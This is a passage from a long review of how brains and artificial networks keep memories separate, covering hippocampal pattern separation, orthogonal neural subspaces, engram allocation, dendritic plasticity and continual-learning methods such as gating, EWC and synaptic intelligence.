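Birds have no obvious dentate gyrus, but black-capped chickadees hide food in thousands of places and find it again. Chettih and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chickadee's hippocampus produces a brief, sparse pattern of firing each time the bird hides food. Each pattern was unique to one hiding place and returned when the bird retrieved the food. Neighboring hiding places had unrelated patterns, even though the birds' place cells fired similarly at them. This is very close to what theorists expect of separate memories, and it suggests that a brain can have both a smooth map of space and a distinct code for each event.

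*Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (Raju, 2026) compared recordings from chickadees, which hide food, and zebra finches, which do not. In chickadees, the difference between the activity patterns for two places correlated more strongly with the distance between those places (0.42 on average, against 0.23 in finches). Nearby places therefore had similar patterns in chickadees, the species with the better memory. This finding concerns the map of space, not the memory of each hiding place, so it does not contradict Chettih and colleagues.

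But Raju's evidence is thin. The clearest chickadee session included only nine neurons, and the finch data came from eight sessions. Raju attributes the chickadees' large capacity to an abrupt transition in how their neurons work together, but in Raju's simulations, recall improved gradually as the code became more orderly.

### Similar pictures in the scanner

Human studies usually test separation with lures, the similar pictures that Zhou and colleagues also used. In *Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampal CA3 and Dentate Gyrus*, Bakker, Kirwan and colleagues (2008) showed pictures of everyday objects to 18 people in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. The volunteers only had to decide whether each object belonged indoors or outdoors. Some pictures appeared twice, and others were followed later by a lure.

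In most of the regions studied, activity drops when a picture repeats. Bakker and colleagues reasoned that a region that separates patterns should respond to a lure as if it were new, while a region that completes patterns should respond as if it were a repeat. They calculated

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{new} - \text{lure}}{\text{new} - \text{repeat}},$$

where each word stands for the average activity that pictures of that kind evoked. A score of 0 means that lures evoked as much activity as new pictures, and a score of 1 means that they evoked as little as repeats. The score was 0.15 in CA3 and the dentate gyrus, which the scanner could not tell apart, and between 0.59 and 0.83 in the other regions.

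Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner was too coarse to show which neurons were active. The same neurons might have fired for both pictures, but faster for the lure because it was slightly new. Another part of the brain might already have separated the pictures. A strong response to lures shows that a region is sensitive to small changes, but not that it reduces overlap.

The pattern of activity across many points in a scan is more informative than the total activity. *fMRI signals of pattern separation in the neocortex and hippocampus* (Nemecz, Homolya and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study in which researchers used a more powerful scanner. They could distinguish two slightly different scenes from activity in the dentate gyrus, but not from activity in other parts of the hippocampus or nearby cortex.

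A picture of a mug may remind people of other mugs, so brain responses to it may reflect recall as well as separation. To avoid this, Nemecz and colleagues showed 39 people abstract fractal images, some of which returned with a small change in appearance or location. CA3 and the dentate gyrus did not respond significantly more to these altered images than to exact repeats. The perirhinal cortex, which helps to recognize objects, was sensitive to changes in appearance, and the parahippocampal cortex, which helps to process scenes and locations, was sensitive to changes in location. Parts of the frontal and parietal cortex responded to both.

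The hippocampus could still separate similar memories without producing this signal, since two distinct patterns can have the same total activity. The cortical signals are no better evidence of separation than the hippocampal signals in the earlier study. But the new result makes the lure test look less reliable, because the hippocampal response may depend on the kind of picture. It also makes it more plausible that some similar inputs are already distinct when they reach the hippocampus.

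### The dispute over concept cells

Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. The electrodes can also record single neurons, which is how researchers discovered concept cells, neurons that respond to a particular person or thing in many forms. The best-known concept cell responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

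In *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus*, Quian Quiroga (2020) argues from single-neuron recordings that people do not store memories in separate patterns. If the same cells fire whenever you see a certain friend, your memories of two meetings with that friend must share those cells. On this view, a memory is a combination of concepts, and two memories overlap where they share concepts. Neuroscience News' *Human Intelligence Just Got Less Mysterious* describes this lack of separation as a key difference from other species that might help explain people's ability to generalize and think creatively.

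In *On pattern separation in the primate, including human, hippocampus*, Rolls replied that pattern separation is especially important in parts of the hippocampus such as the dentate gyrus and CA3. Cells with overlapping responses elsewhere would not count against the theory. Rolls also questioned what kind of investigation could show that people lack pattern separation, and compared the human findings with those from other species.

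The hippocampus can separate two memories even if some cells respond to both. Two meetings with the same friend probably produce very similar inputs. If the two input patterns shared 80% of their active cells and the hippocampal patterns shared only 40%, the hippocampus would have separated them. Mice have such shared cells too. In a mouse study that Borzello and colleagues describe, 10% of granule cells fired in both a familiar and a new virtual environment, with similar place fields, while most of the others responded differently to the two.

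Cells that respond to only one event would also be much harder to find than concept cells. Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, analyzed recordings of 736 hippocampal neurons from 79 sessions, or about nine per session. If 1% of neurons responded to any given picture, the electrodes would detect a responding neuron for only about one picture in eleven.

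Tallman and colleagues therefore looked for rare, very strong responses in the pooled data. The patients had seen pictures and later had to recognize them among new ones. If a few neurons store each picture, old pictures should produce more extreme responses than new ones. The researchers measured this with skewness, which is higher when a distribution has a long tail of large values. In the hippocampus, skewness was 4.17 for old pictures and 3.05 for new ones (P = 0.070). In the amygdala, a neighboring region, it was slightly lower for old pictures. The difference between the two regions was only just significant (P = 0.049 in a one-tailed test). The effect in the hippocampus was clearer when the analysis included only cases in which a neuron's firing had increased when the patient first saw the picture (6.79 against 3.05, P = 0.004).

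Wixted and colleagues had already found similar signs of sparse coding, and this analysis extends that finding to another group's data. But it did not test whether similar pictures produced less similar patterns in the hippocampus than in its inputs. Settling the dispute would probably require recording from both the entorhinal cortex and the dentate gyrus in the same people while they form memories of similar events.

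## Orthogonal subspaces in populations of neurons

The hippocampus seems to keep many memories apart by changing which cells fire. Much of the cortex is less able to do this, because its neurons often respond to several things, such as a sound, the memory of an earlier sound and a planned movement. But orthogonal patterns of activity can share the same neurons, so several signals can stay separable in one population without separate types of cell, as Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) explain in *The geometry of cognition*.

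### One population, two readouts

Suppose three neurons drive a muscle, each with a weight of 1, so the muscle responds to the sum of their changes in firing rate. If all three fire 5 pulses per second faster than usual, the pattern is (5, 5, 5) and the muscle receives 15. If the first speeds up by 5 and the second slows down by 5, the pattern is (5, −5, 0) and the muscle receives 0. The direction (1, 1, 1) is output-potent, because activity along it moves the muscle. The patterns whose entries sum to zero form the null space, which here is a plane. This plane also contains (5, 5, −10), so the neurons could hold either of two plans without moving the muscle.

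Another brain area can receive input from the same three neurons, with weights of 1, −1 and 0. It receives 10 from the plan (5, −5, 0) and nothing from the movement signal (5, 5, 5). If both signals occur together, the activity is their sum, (10, 0, 5). The muscle still receives 15 and the other area still receives 10, so there is no crosstalk.

This works only if the neurons can slow down enough. If the second neuron's resting rate were 3 pulses per second, it could fall by only 3, so the plan would become (5, −3, 0) and the muscle would receive 2.

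### How to measure separation

The simplest measure is the angle between two coding directions. A coding direction is the difference between a population's average responses to two alternatives, such as a high tone and a low tone.

Signals with more than two alternatives usually fill a subspace of two or more dimensions, and two such subspaces have several principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions orthogonal to those already chosen in the same subspace. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values (stretching factors) of $Q_1^{\top}Q_2$. A floor and a wall have a principal angle of 0°, because they share the line where they meet, and another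 of 90°, so reporting only the larger angle would miss the overlap.

Angles also ignore how much activity lies along each direction, so researchers often use cross-projection. They start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which the rest varies most, and so on. They do this for one period of a task and then ask how much of the variance in another period falls along the same directions. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, turned this into an alignment index:

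$$A = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}\left(D_{\text{move}}^{\top}\, C_{\text{prep}}\, D_{\text{move}}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sigma_i(C_{\text{prep}})}.$$

$D_{\text{move}}$ contains the ten main directions of activity during movement, and $C_{\text{prep}}$ is the covariance matrix of activity during preparation. The numerator is the preparatory variance along the ten movement directions, and the denominator is the most preparatory variance that any ten directions could capture. An index of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means complete overlap.

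Overlap between two signals looks smaller when measured by variance, because variance is a squared quantity. If each signal lies along one direction and the cosine between the two directions is 0.42, each direction captures 18% of the other signal's variance, but a readout along one direction picks up 42% of the other signal's amplitude.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so two subspaces may overlap little just by chance. With 127 neurons, ten random directions capture only about 8% of the variance. Comparing the data with completely random directions is also misleading, because neurons' activity is correlated and fills far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. If activity varied equally in just 20 dimensions, ten random directions within them would capture half the variance. A fair test compares the data with random subspaces drawn to match the correlations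 in the recorded activity.

Noise also pushes estimated angles toward 90°. If a researcher estimates the same direction twice, with random error as large as the signal each time, the two estimates will be about 60° apart (a cosine of about 0.5), even though the true angle is zero. Splitting the trials for one condition in half and measuring the angle between the directions estimated from each half shows how much of an angle is due to noise.

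PCA can also produce orthogonality by itself, because its components are always at right angles. If a single PCA assigns a sound to the first component and the memory of that sound to the second, the right angle between them comes from the method. Running a separate PCA for each signal avoids this, because the angle between the signals can then take any value.

### Preparing a movement without making it

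While a monkey waits for permission to reach for a target, neurons in its motor cortex change their firing but its arm stays still. According to Lebedev's *Cortical activity in the null space* (2017), the standard explanation was that preparatory activity is a version of movement activity too weak to cause movement. Kaufman and colleagues proposed in 2014 that it instead lies mainly in the null space. They recorded from monkeys' primary motor cortex and the neighboring dorsal premotor cortex before straight and curved reaches, and found that preparatory activity mostly avoided the directions related to muscle activity during movement. Lebedev objected that this appears to contradict some earlier results.

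Elsayed and colleagues found a more complete separation. Two monkeys saw one of eight targets, waited for a signal, and then reached for the target. The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, and compared 300 milliseconds of preparation with 300 milliseconds around the start of the movement. Most neurons were active in both periods, and there was no sign of separate preparation and movement cells. But two neurons with similar activity during preparation often differed during movement. How similar a pair was during preparation explained only about 10% of the variation in how similar it was during movement.

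The ten main directions of preparatory activity captured very little of the movement activity, and vice versa. Elsayed and colleagues ran PCA separately for each period, so the method did not force this result. They also drew 10,000 sets of random subspaces that matched the correlations in the real data. The alignment index, which measures overlap between subspaces, was close to zero for the monkeys' data and significantly lower than for the random subspaces (P < 0.001), so high dimensionality does not explain the separation either. The same pattern appeared in older recordings, including those that Kaufman and colleagues used.

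The result applies only to activity that differs between reaches, because the researchers first subtracted the average response to all eight targets at each moment. A signal common to every reach, such as one that triggers movement, could still overlap with preparatory activity.

Orthogonal subspaces can still exchange information. The state of the preparatory subspace predicted the later state of the movement subspace, with an R² of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. Elsayed and colleagues infer that activity flows from the preparatory subspace into the movement subspace just before the arm moves. Part of the fit might only reflect that both codes arrange the eight directions in a similar order, but the timing also suggests a transfer.

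Keeping the arm still does not require this much separation, since preparatory activity only has to avoid the few directions that drive muscles. Elsayed and colleagues compared the recordings with four models of motor cortex. All four had much more overlap between preparatory and movement activity than the monkeys did, even though three of them kept preparatory activity out of the muscle-driving directions. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the extra separation might make the circuit more flexible or help it learn.

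*Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* reports the same sequence of preparatory and movement activity whether monkeys initiated a reach themselves or made one almost automatically. Preparatory activity led movement by only a few tens of milliseconds in the automatic reaches and was strongest just before the arm moved in the self-initiated ones. It therefore seems to set up a movement rather than hold it back.

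Similar patterns occur outside the motor cortex. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* studied mice that licked to report a visual change. It used activity in the nuclei that drive licking to define the movement-related directions in neural activity space, then looked in each brain region for preparatory activity orthogonal to them. In many regions that accumulated evidence for the decision, preparatory activity patterns differed from those during the lick.

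Keeping activity in a null space may also require active control. Neurons excite and inhibit one another, so activity that starts in the null space can drift out of it. In the model from *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity strayed slightly outside the null space early on, which caused the simulated hand to drift. A penalty for premature movement could fix this if the circuit used feedback to correct its activity, but a simple control signal without feedback could not contain the drift.

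The brain has other ways to prepare without moving. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) studied a frontal area that helps monkeys' eyes follow moving objects. Preparatory firing there predicted the coming eye movement, and the population reorganized only partly between preparation and movement. They propose that this area sets the gain, which is how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. Because the gain multiplies the visual motion signal, the eyes can stay still without a null space when nothing is moving, even if the gain is high.

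### Rotating a sound into a memory

In the motor cortex, preparation and movement happen mostly at different times. Memories are harder to protect from interference, because new sensations keep arriving in the same neurons. Libby and Buschman (2021) recorded from the auditory cortex of mice that were learning, just by listening, which sounds usually followed which. The population represented the current sound and the memory of a recent sound along orthogonal directions.

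A mixture of two kinds of neuron produced the rotation. Stable neurons kept the same preference after the sound ended, while switching neurons reversed theirs. For example, one stable and one switching neuron might both fire more for sound A than for sound B while the sound plays, so the coding direction is (1, 1). Afterwards, the stable neuron still prefers A but the switching neuron prefers B, so the coding direction becomes (1, −1). The dot product of these directions is zero, so a new sound that changes activity along (1, 1) will not affect a readout of the memory along (1, −1).

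With many equally selective neurons, of which a fraction $s$ switch, the cosine between the sensory and memory directions is

$$\cos\theta = (1-s) - s = 1 - 2s.$$

If a quarter of the neurons switch, the angle between the sensation and the memory is 60°, and if half switch, it is 90°. If all switch, the memory lies along the same line as the sensation but points the opposite way, so a new sound could cancel the memory or strengthen a false one.

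Libby and Buschman's theoretical model suggests that this kind of rotation is an efficient way to make orthogonal codes and protect memories from new sounds. The recordings show that the rotation happens, but the mice did not have to report what they remembered, so the experiment could not test whether a larger rotation improved their memory.

### A subspace for each item in a sequence

If a brain remembered a sequence by adding together its patterns for locations A and B, "A then B" would look the same as "B then A". Xie and colleagues (2022) studied how the prefrontal cortex avoids this problem. Monkeys saw three of six possible locations, waited, and then looked at the same three in order. As Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026) describe the result in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, activity during the wait split into three nearly orthogonal two-dimensional subspaces, one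 for each position in the sequence. Within each subspace, the six locations formed a hexagon, as they did on the screen.

Each subspace works like a slot that can hold any location. Many neurons contributed to only one slot, so the separation probably came partly from using different cells and partly from different patterns in shared cells.

In a later experiment, monkeys saw two locations and only then learned whether to report them forward or backward. According to Donnarumma and colleagues, the subspace for the first location on forward trials matched the subspace for the second location on backward trials. The monkeys had to report each of these locations first. The subspaces therefore seem to follow the order in which the monkeys planned to report the locations, not the order in which they saw them.

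Donnarumma and colleagues built a model that infers the most likely series of actions for reaching a goal. Its estimate for each step depends on the steps before and after, so it has to represent all the steps at once. For the three-location task, the model had 18 groups of simulated neurons, one for each location at each step. An analysis like the one Xie and colleagues used on the monkeys found three nearly orthogonal subspaces.

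The model provides a good reason to represent every step at once, but it explains less about why the subspaces are at right angles. Different groups of neurons represent different steps in the model, so the right angles were largely built in. Donnarumma and colleagues acknowledge that the subspaces in real brains may share more neurons. They also mention networks that developed similar slots when researchers trained them on spatial planning. Because those networks had to learn the slots, they are stronger evidence that the task itself favors slots.

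### Targets and distractors that overlap

Sapountzis, Antoniadou and Gregoriou (2025), in *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction*, found an important case in which the brain does not give orthogonal codes to competing signals that it has to avoid confusing. They trained two monkeys to find a target among eight shapes. On some trials, one shape stood out because it had a different color from the rest. This salient distractor was never the target.

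Sapountzis and colleagues recorded from 534 units (single neurons or small clusters) in the frontal eye field and 598 in the lateral intraparietal area, two regions that help decide where to look. Shortly after the shapes appeared, they could decode the location of the target or the distractor from activity in either region with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. They then searched for two orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces, one that captured as much of the target code as possible and one that did the same for the distractor code.

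| Variance captured | Frontal eye field | Lateral intraparietal area |
|---|---|---|
| Target code in the target subspace | 83% | 90% |
| Distractor code in the distractor subspace | 84% | 89% |
| Target code in the distractor subspace | 18% | 12% |
| Distractor code in the target subspace | 17% | 13% |

Each percentage is a share of the most that any five dimensions could capture. If the two codes had been orthogonal, the last two rows would have been close to zero. The overlap also carried information, because a decoder could find the location of the target or the distractor from activity in the other's subspace. Many units responded to both locations, but they contributed no more to the shared activity than the other units did.

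Substantial overlap is compatible with good performance, since these monkeys ignored the distractor very well. They looked at it first on about 1.5% of trials, compared with 12.5% for random search, and they found the target faster when the distractor was present (330 against 363 milliseconds for one monkey, and 541 against 694 for the other). Sapountzis and colleagues suggest that the overlap could be how salient objects interfere with a search.

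One reason may be that the brain weakened the distractor's signal. The frontal eye field responded 10.6% less to the salient distractor than to the other distractors, and the lateral intraparietal area 4.3% less. In the frontal eye field only, responses to distractors were also weaker on trials when the monkeys found the target quickly. The frontal eye field had more overlap, so suppression may have made up for the lack of orthogonality there.

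A downstream area can also learn to ignore a signal that overlaps with the one it needs, as a simple network does with the error-correcting rule. It only has to read along a direction orthogonal to the unwanted signal. In the simplest case, where each code lies along one direction and the overlap in variance is 18%, this would reduce the target signal's strength by about 9%.

Sapountzis and colleagues report no comparison with random subspaces, so the 12% to 18% overlap might be more or less than chance would produce. They also had too few trials to test whether the codes became more orthogonal when the monkeys searched quickly. The finding rules out strict orthogonality in this task, but not a partial separation that helps.

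### Does a larger angle go with better memory?

If orthogonality protects memories, distractors should do more damage when the angle between the memory and distractor subspaces is smaller. In *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, Degutis, Weber and colleagues (2025) found a hint of this. They reanalyzed brain scans of people who had to remember the tilt of a striped pattern for 13 seconds while another striped pattern appeared. In the visual cortex, the subspaces for the remembered and visible patterns differed more than subspaces estimated from two halves of the same data, so noise alone could not explain the angle between them. This held in two experiments, one with six people (P = 0.03) and one with seven (P < 0.001).

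The angle was smaller in the second experiment, where the distractors made people's memories less accurate. But Degutis and colleagues call the difference only nominal, and the distractors also flickered differently in the two experiments. Nobody has checked whether a smaller angle on a given trial predicts a larger error. Degutis and colleagues also suggest that memory and perception may use different layers of the visual cortex. If so, separate cells would produce much of the angle.

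Zhu, Garin and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal measures of monkey brain structure and activity through adolescence*, followed eight monkeys from about three to seven years of age, equivalent to roughly nine to 21 in humans. The monkeys had to remember where a cue had appeared and, in one version of the task, ignore a later distractor. The researchers measured the angle between the prefrontal codes for cues and distractors in four of the monkeys. The angle grew during early adolescence, peaked about four months before the midpoint, then fell slightly before leveling off. The monkeys' memory in the distractor task also became more precise, mostly during early adolescence.

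The codes were not fully orthogonal, at least early on. In one example from 20 months before the midpoint, the angle between their planes was 44°. Zhu and colleagues also reduced the activity to three dimensions before measuring the angle. Two planes through the same point in three dimensions always share a line, so even an angle of 90° would have left some overlap.

Many other things changed as the monkeys grew up. In the version of the task without a distractor, the smoothed curve for the neurons' baseline firing rate correlated almost perfectly (−0.997) with the one for the size of the monkeys' memory errors. Two smooth curves that both change quickly and then level off will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other. The growing angle fits the idea that orthogonality helps monkeys resist distraction, but several other changes in the same brains could also explain the improvement.

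### From right angles to protection

Orthogonality prevents crosstalk only if the receiving cells read along suitable directions. Researchers can estimate those directions in the motor cortex by recording from muscles. For most memory codes, nobody knows which cells read the memory or what weights they use. A decoder fitted to the recordings shows what information is available, but the brain may not read it the same way.

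Orthogonal codes might have purposes besides preventing interference. Donnarumma and colleagues argue that separate slots let the brain revise an early step of a plan in light of a later one. In the motor cortex, separate subspaces might support different kinds of computation. But partly aligned codes can help an animal generalize from one situation to another.

Direct causal evidence is missing. No one seems to have run an experiment on orthogonal subspaces like the one in which Lin and colleagues made fruit flies' odor patterns overlap. Donnarumma and colleagues propose disturbing the short-lived subspaces that represent each location as it appears. Their model predicts that this would make monkeys infer the wrong sequence. The experiment would test whether those sensory signals matter, but not whether the angle between sensory and memory signals matters.

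Brain-computer interfaces give researchers more control. Researchers choose how neural activity moves a cursor, so they know exactly which directions are output-null. Bayones and colleagues note that such experiments can show how the existing structure of activity constrains learning. In a 2014 experiment, Sadtler and colleagues found that monkeys could quickly learn new ways of controlling a cursor that used their neurons' usual patterns of joint activity, but had much more trouble with ones that required unfamiliar patterns. This is causal evidence that the geometry of activity limits what a population can learn in a short time. It also suggests that a brain cannot simply rotate an interfering signal into any direction it needs.

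It would be difficult to test directly whether orthogonality protects a memory from a distractor, because the two signals share neurons and silencing those neurons would damage both. Researchers would have to excite some neurons and inhibit others to push the population's activity in a chosen direction. If orthogonality protects the memory, a push along the distractor's direction should leave the memory intact, while an equally strong push along the memory's direction should distort it.

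## Separating memories by cell, dendrite and time

Orthogonal patterns limit crosstalk, but a brain also has to limit overwriting. It could store a new memory in different cells, or on different dendritic branches of the same cells. It could also make old connections harder to change, or rehearse old memories while it learns new ones. Engineers have built artificial networks based on each of these ideas.

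### Which cells store a memory

Neuroscientists call the cells that store a memory its engram. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) counts a group of cells as an engram only if silencing them impairs recall and reactivating them triggers recall.

Neurons that are more excitable (quicker to fire) than their neighbors during an event are more likely to join its engram. Joining an engram also makes a neuron more excitable for some hours, so a second event on the same day should recruit many of the same cells. An event a week later should recruit mostly different ones.

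Rashid and colleagues (2016), in *Competition between engrams influences fear memory formation and recall*, tested this in the lateral amygdala, a region that stores fear memories. They gave mice two frightening experiences, varied the time between them, and used light to control how excitable the neurons were. Memories of events close together shared cells, while memories of events further apart used separate ones. According to the review *How Fear Memory is Updated*, memories share cells when the events are less than six hours apart and use separate cells when they are more than a day apart.

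The same thing happens in the hippocampus. In *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time*, Cai, Aharoni and colleagues (2016) let mice explore one new place, then a second a week later and a third five hours after that. In CA1, the cells active in the second and third places overlapped more than the cells active in the first and third. Using a second method, which labels active cells, they found no more overlap than chance between places visited a week apart.

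Sharing cells affected the mice's behavior. After a shock in the third place, they froze as much in the second, where nothing bad had happened, as in the third, but significantly less in the first. Yet the memories of the second and third places remained distinct despite sharing many cells. Five days of harmless visits to the second place did not reduce the mice's fear of the third, so new learning about one place did not overwrite the memory of the other.

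Older mice had no extra overlap between the cells active in two places visited five hours apart, and their fear did not spread from one place to the other. Cai and colleagues then used a drug to make the same scattered CA1 cells more excitable before both visits, and the fear spread again. It spread less when the mice received the drug only before the second visit. This is good causal evidence that shared cells link memories, but weaker evidence that separate cells protect them, because the experiment increased sharing and measured the spread of fear, not damage to an older memory.

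Besides the time between events, later brain activity can affect whether memories become linked. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* describes memories that became linked days after they formed, when the cells for both became active together during later rest. Different cells can also support the same memory. *Excitability-Independent Memory Allocation for Repeated Event* reports that when mice repeated the same fear training 24 hours later, new amygdala cells took over and the original ones became unnecessary.

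New neurons may harm old memories. In simulations by van der Meer and Grasman, newborn granule cells protected memories from one another. But Colón and colleagues describe mouse experiments in which the growth of new cells gradually made memories less precise, and stopping that growth kept the memories precise. Engineers sometimes add new units to an artificial network for each task, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) compares to the growth of new neurons.

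### Branches within one neuron

A neuron receives most of its input on its dendrites, branches that carry thousands of synapses. When enough synapses on a branch are active together, the branch can produce its own electrical spike, which lets in calcium and can strengthen the active synapses. If two tasks trigger spikes on different branches of a neuron, the neuron can take part in both, and learning each task changes different synapses.

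Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca(2+) spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, found that different movement tasks triggered calcium spikes on different branches of the same neurons in the motor cortex of mice. Synapses active during a spike stayed stronger for a long time. When the researchers inactivated inhibitory neurons that contain somatostatin, the tasks often triggered spikes on the same branches. Synapses strengthened by one task then became weaker if they were active a few seconds before a spike from the other task. Learning the second task also undid the mice's improvement on the first.

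This experiment comes closest to a causal test of whether separation prevents overwriting, and it traces the damage to particular synapses. But somatostatin neurons do more than assign tasks to branches, so inactivating them might have disrupted learning in several ways. In the dentate gyrus, for example, they limit how many cells join an engram, as Colón and colleagues note.

It is also unclear how often branches act alone. Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making* that Cichon and Gan imaged only short stretches of dendrite, which makes it hard to tell a spike on one branch from activity throughout the cell. Kerlin's team imaged much longer stretches while mice decided which way to lick. After they corrected for false positives, only about 4% of strong dendritic signals in the upper layers of the cortex occurred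 without matching activity in the cell body. In layer 5, where Cichon and Gan had worked, about 15% occurred without matching activity in the main trunk of the dendrite. Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019) also found in *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons* that dendrites and cell bodies were usually active together.

These results are evidence against branches acting as mostly independent processors, but learning might not require that much independence. When Kerlin and colleagues subtracted the activity common to the whole cell, the remaining task-related signals differed between branches. These differences could determine which synapses change.

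Dendritic branches can also link memories. Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories*, studied a cortical region that helps mice remember places. When mice explored two places five hours apart, both visits tended to activate the same dendritic segments, and new clusters of synapses grew on the same segments after each visit. This did not happen when the visits were a week apart. Reactivating the dendrites from the first visit was enough to link two memories that would otherwise have stayed independent.

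Shared dendritic branches were associated with overwriting in one experiment and with links that looked useful in the other. Overlap does the most damage when the old and new memories require conflicting responses, which may explain the difference. The two movement tasks require different outputs from the same muscles, while the two harmless places require no conflicting responses.

### Switching units on and off

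Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, turned the idea of separate branches into a simple method for artificial networks. For each task, context-dependent gating switches off a randomly chosen 80% of the hidden units (those between input and output), and the same units are off whenever the network returns to that task. Training can change a connection between two hidden units only when both are on.

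Masse and colleagues tested the method on permuted MNIST, a benchmark made from images of handwritten digits. Each task scrambles the 784 pixels in a different fixed way, so the network has to learn to recognize the digits again. An ordinary network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units reached 98.5% accuracy on a single task. After it learned 100 tasks in a row, its average accuracy across all of them fell to 19.1%, compared with 10% for guessing. With gating alone, the average was 97.1% after 10 tasks but fell to 61.4% after 100.

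Chance overlap explains much of this decline. Each task uses 20% of the units in each layer, so it uses a given connection between the two hidden layers with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Of the connections between those layers that the first task used, the share that later tasks never touch is

$$0.96^{9} \approx 69\% \ \text{after 10 tasks}, \qquad 0.96^{99} \approx 2\% \ \text{after 100}.$$

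Avoiding all overlap is not a solution either, because only five separate groups of this size would fit in the network.

Gating also requires someone to tell the network which task it is doing, both in training and in use. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes identifying the task automatically as difficult. This is a serious limitation for a chat model's safeguards, since harmful requests do not arrive with a label. Gradient routing, which restricts the parameters that each kind of data can update, needs such labels only during training.

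Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, built a network that can choose its own active units. Each artificial neuron has several dendritic segments, which receive a separate list of numbers $c$ that describes the context. The neuron's output is

$$y = (w \cdot x + b)\,\sigma\!\left(\max_j\, u_j \cdot c\right),$$

where $x$ is the ordinary input, $w$ and $b$ are the ordinary weights and offset, and $u_j$ holds the weights of segment $j$. The function $\sigma$ turns the strongest segment's response into a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the ordinary output. Only the most active neurons in each layer then stay on. Training changes the weights of those neurons and, on each of them, only the segment that responded most strongly. Different tasks come to use sparse and mostly separate sets of neurons without anyone assigning them.

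On permuted MNIST, the context was the average of all the training images for a task. To classify a new image, the network used whichever stored average was closest, so it did not need a task label. One version did not need task labels during training either, because a statistical test detected when the images had changed. After 100 tasks, accuracy was 81.4% with task labels in training and 76.9% without them.

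Recognizing the task this way works well here because each scrambling of the pixels produces a distinctive average image. It would be much less reliable for telling a toxicologist's question about a poison from a poisoner's, since the two might use nearly the same words.

Iyer and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks at once. The network with dendrites succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary network. The gain was largest on the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, where success rose from 17.3% to 47.7%. Both networks received the task label and trained on all ten tasks throughout. The experiment therefore shows less interference between tasks learned together, but it didn't test whether dendrites help a network remember a task after training on it stops.

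### Making important connections harder to change

Brains may also protect memories at individual synapses. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny bumps that can last from seconds to years. Learning a skill goes along with the growth of new spines and the stabilization of some of them. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick and colleagues based a training method on this idea, called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After the network learns a task, EWC estimates how much each weight matters to it. While the network learns the next task, EWC adds a penalty for changing the important weights:

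$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the new task} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight's current value, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of the old task, $F_i$ is its importance, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

In the two-unit memory described earlier, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), ordinary error correction on the second pair damaged the answer to the first. The first input activates only the first unit, so only that unit's weights matter to the old answer. A strong penalty would hold them still and leave all the learning to the second unit's weights, which would change from zero to $1.25\,y_2 - 0.75\,y_1$. The response to the second input would then be

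$$0.6\,y_1 + 0.8\,(1.25\,y_2 - 0.75\,y_1) = y_2,$$

and the response to the first would still be exactly $y_1$.

EWC would do worse if the first input were (0.7, 0.7). Every weight would then matter equally to the old answer, and EWC would penalize even combinations of changes that cancel out, because it protects each weight separately. Projected updates protect directions instead, by removing the part of a change that would disturb old responses.

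Masse and colleagues compared EWC with synaptic intelligence (SI), a similar method that estimates importance during training instead of afterwards. Both worked well for 10 tasks and less well for 100. As more weights became important, too few remained free for new tasks, and accuracy on each new task fell. Gating eased this problem by reducing the average importance that SI assigned to a connection in the first layer from 0.79 to 0.22, which left the network freer to learn.

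The table gives average accuracy on permuted MNIST over all the tasks learned. The dendrite results come from Iyer and colleagues and the rest from Masse and colleagues, who used networks of nearly the same size.

| Method | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks | Needs to know the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 52.5% | 19.1% | Never |
| EWC | 95.3% | 70.8% | In training |
| SI | 97.0% | 82.3% | In training |
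| Gating | 97.1% | 61.4% | In training and use |
| Gating with EWC or SI | Not given | 95.4% | In training and use |
| Dendrites, task given in training | 94.6% | 81.4% | In training |
| Dendrites, task not given | 94.3% | 76.9% | Never |
| Dendrites with SI | 97.2% | 91.6% | In training |

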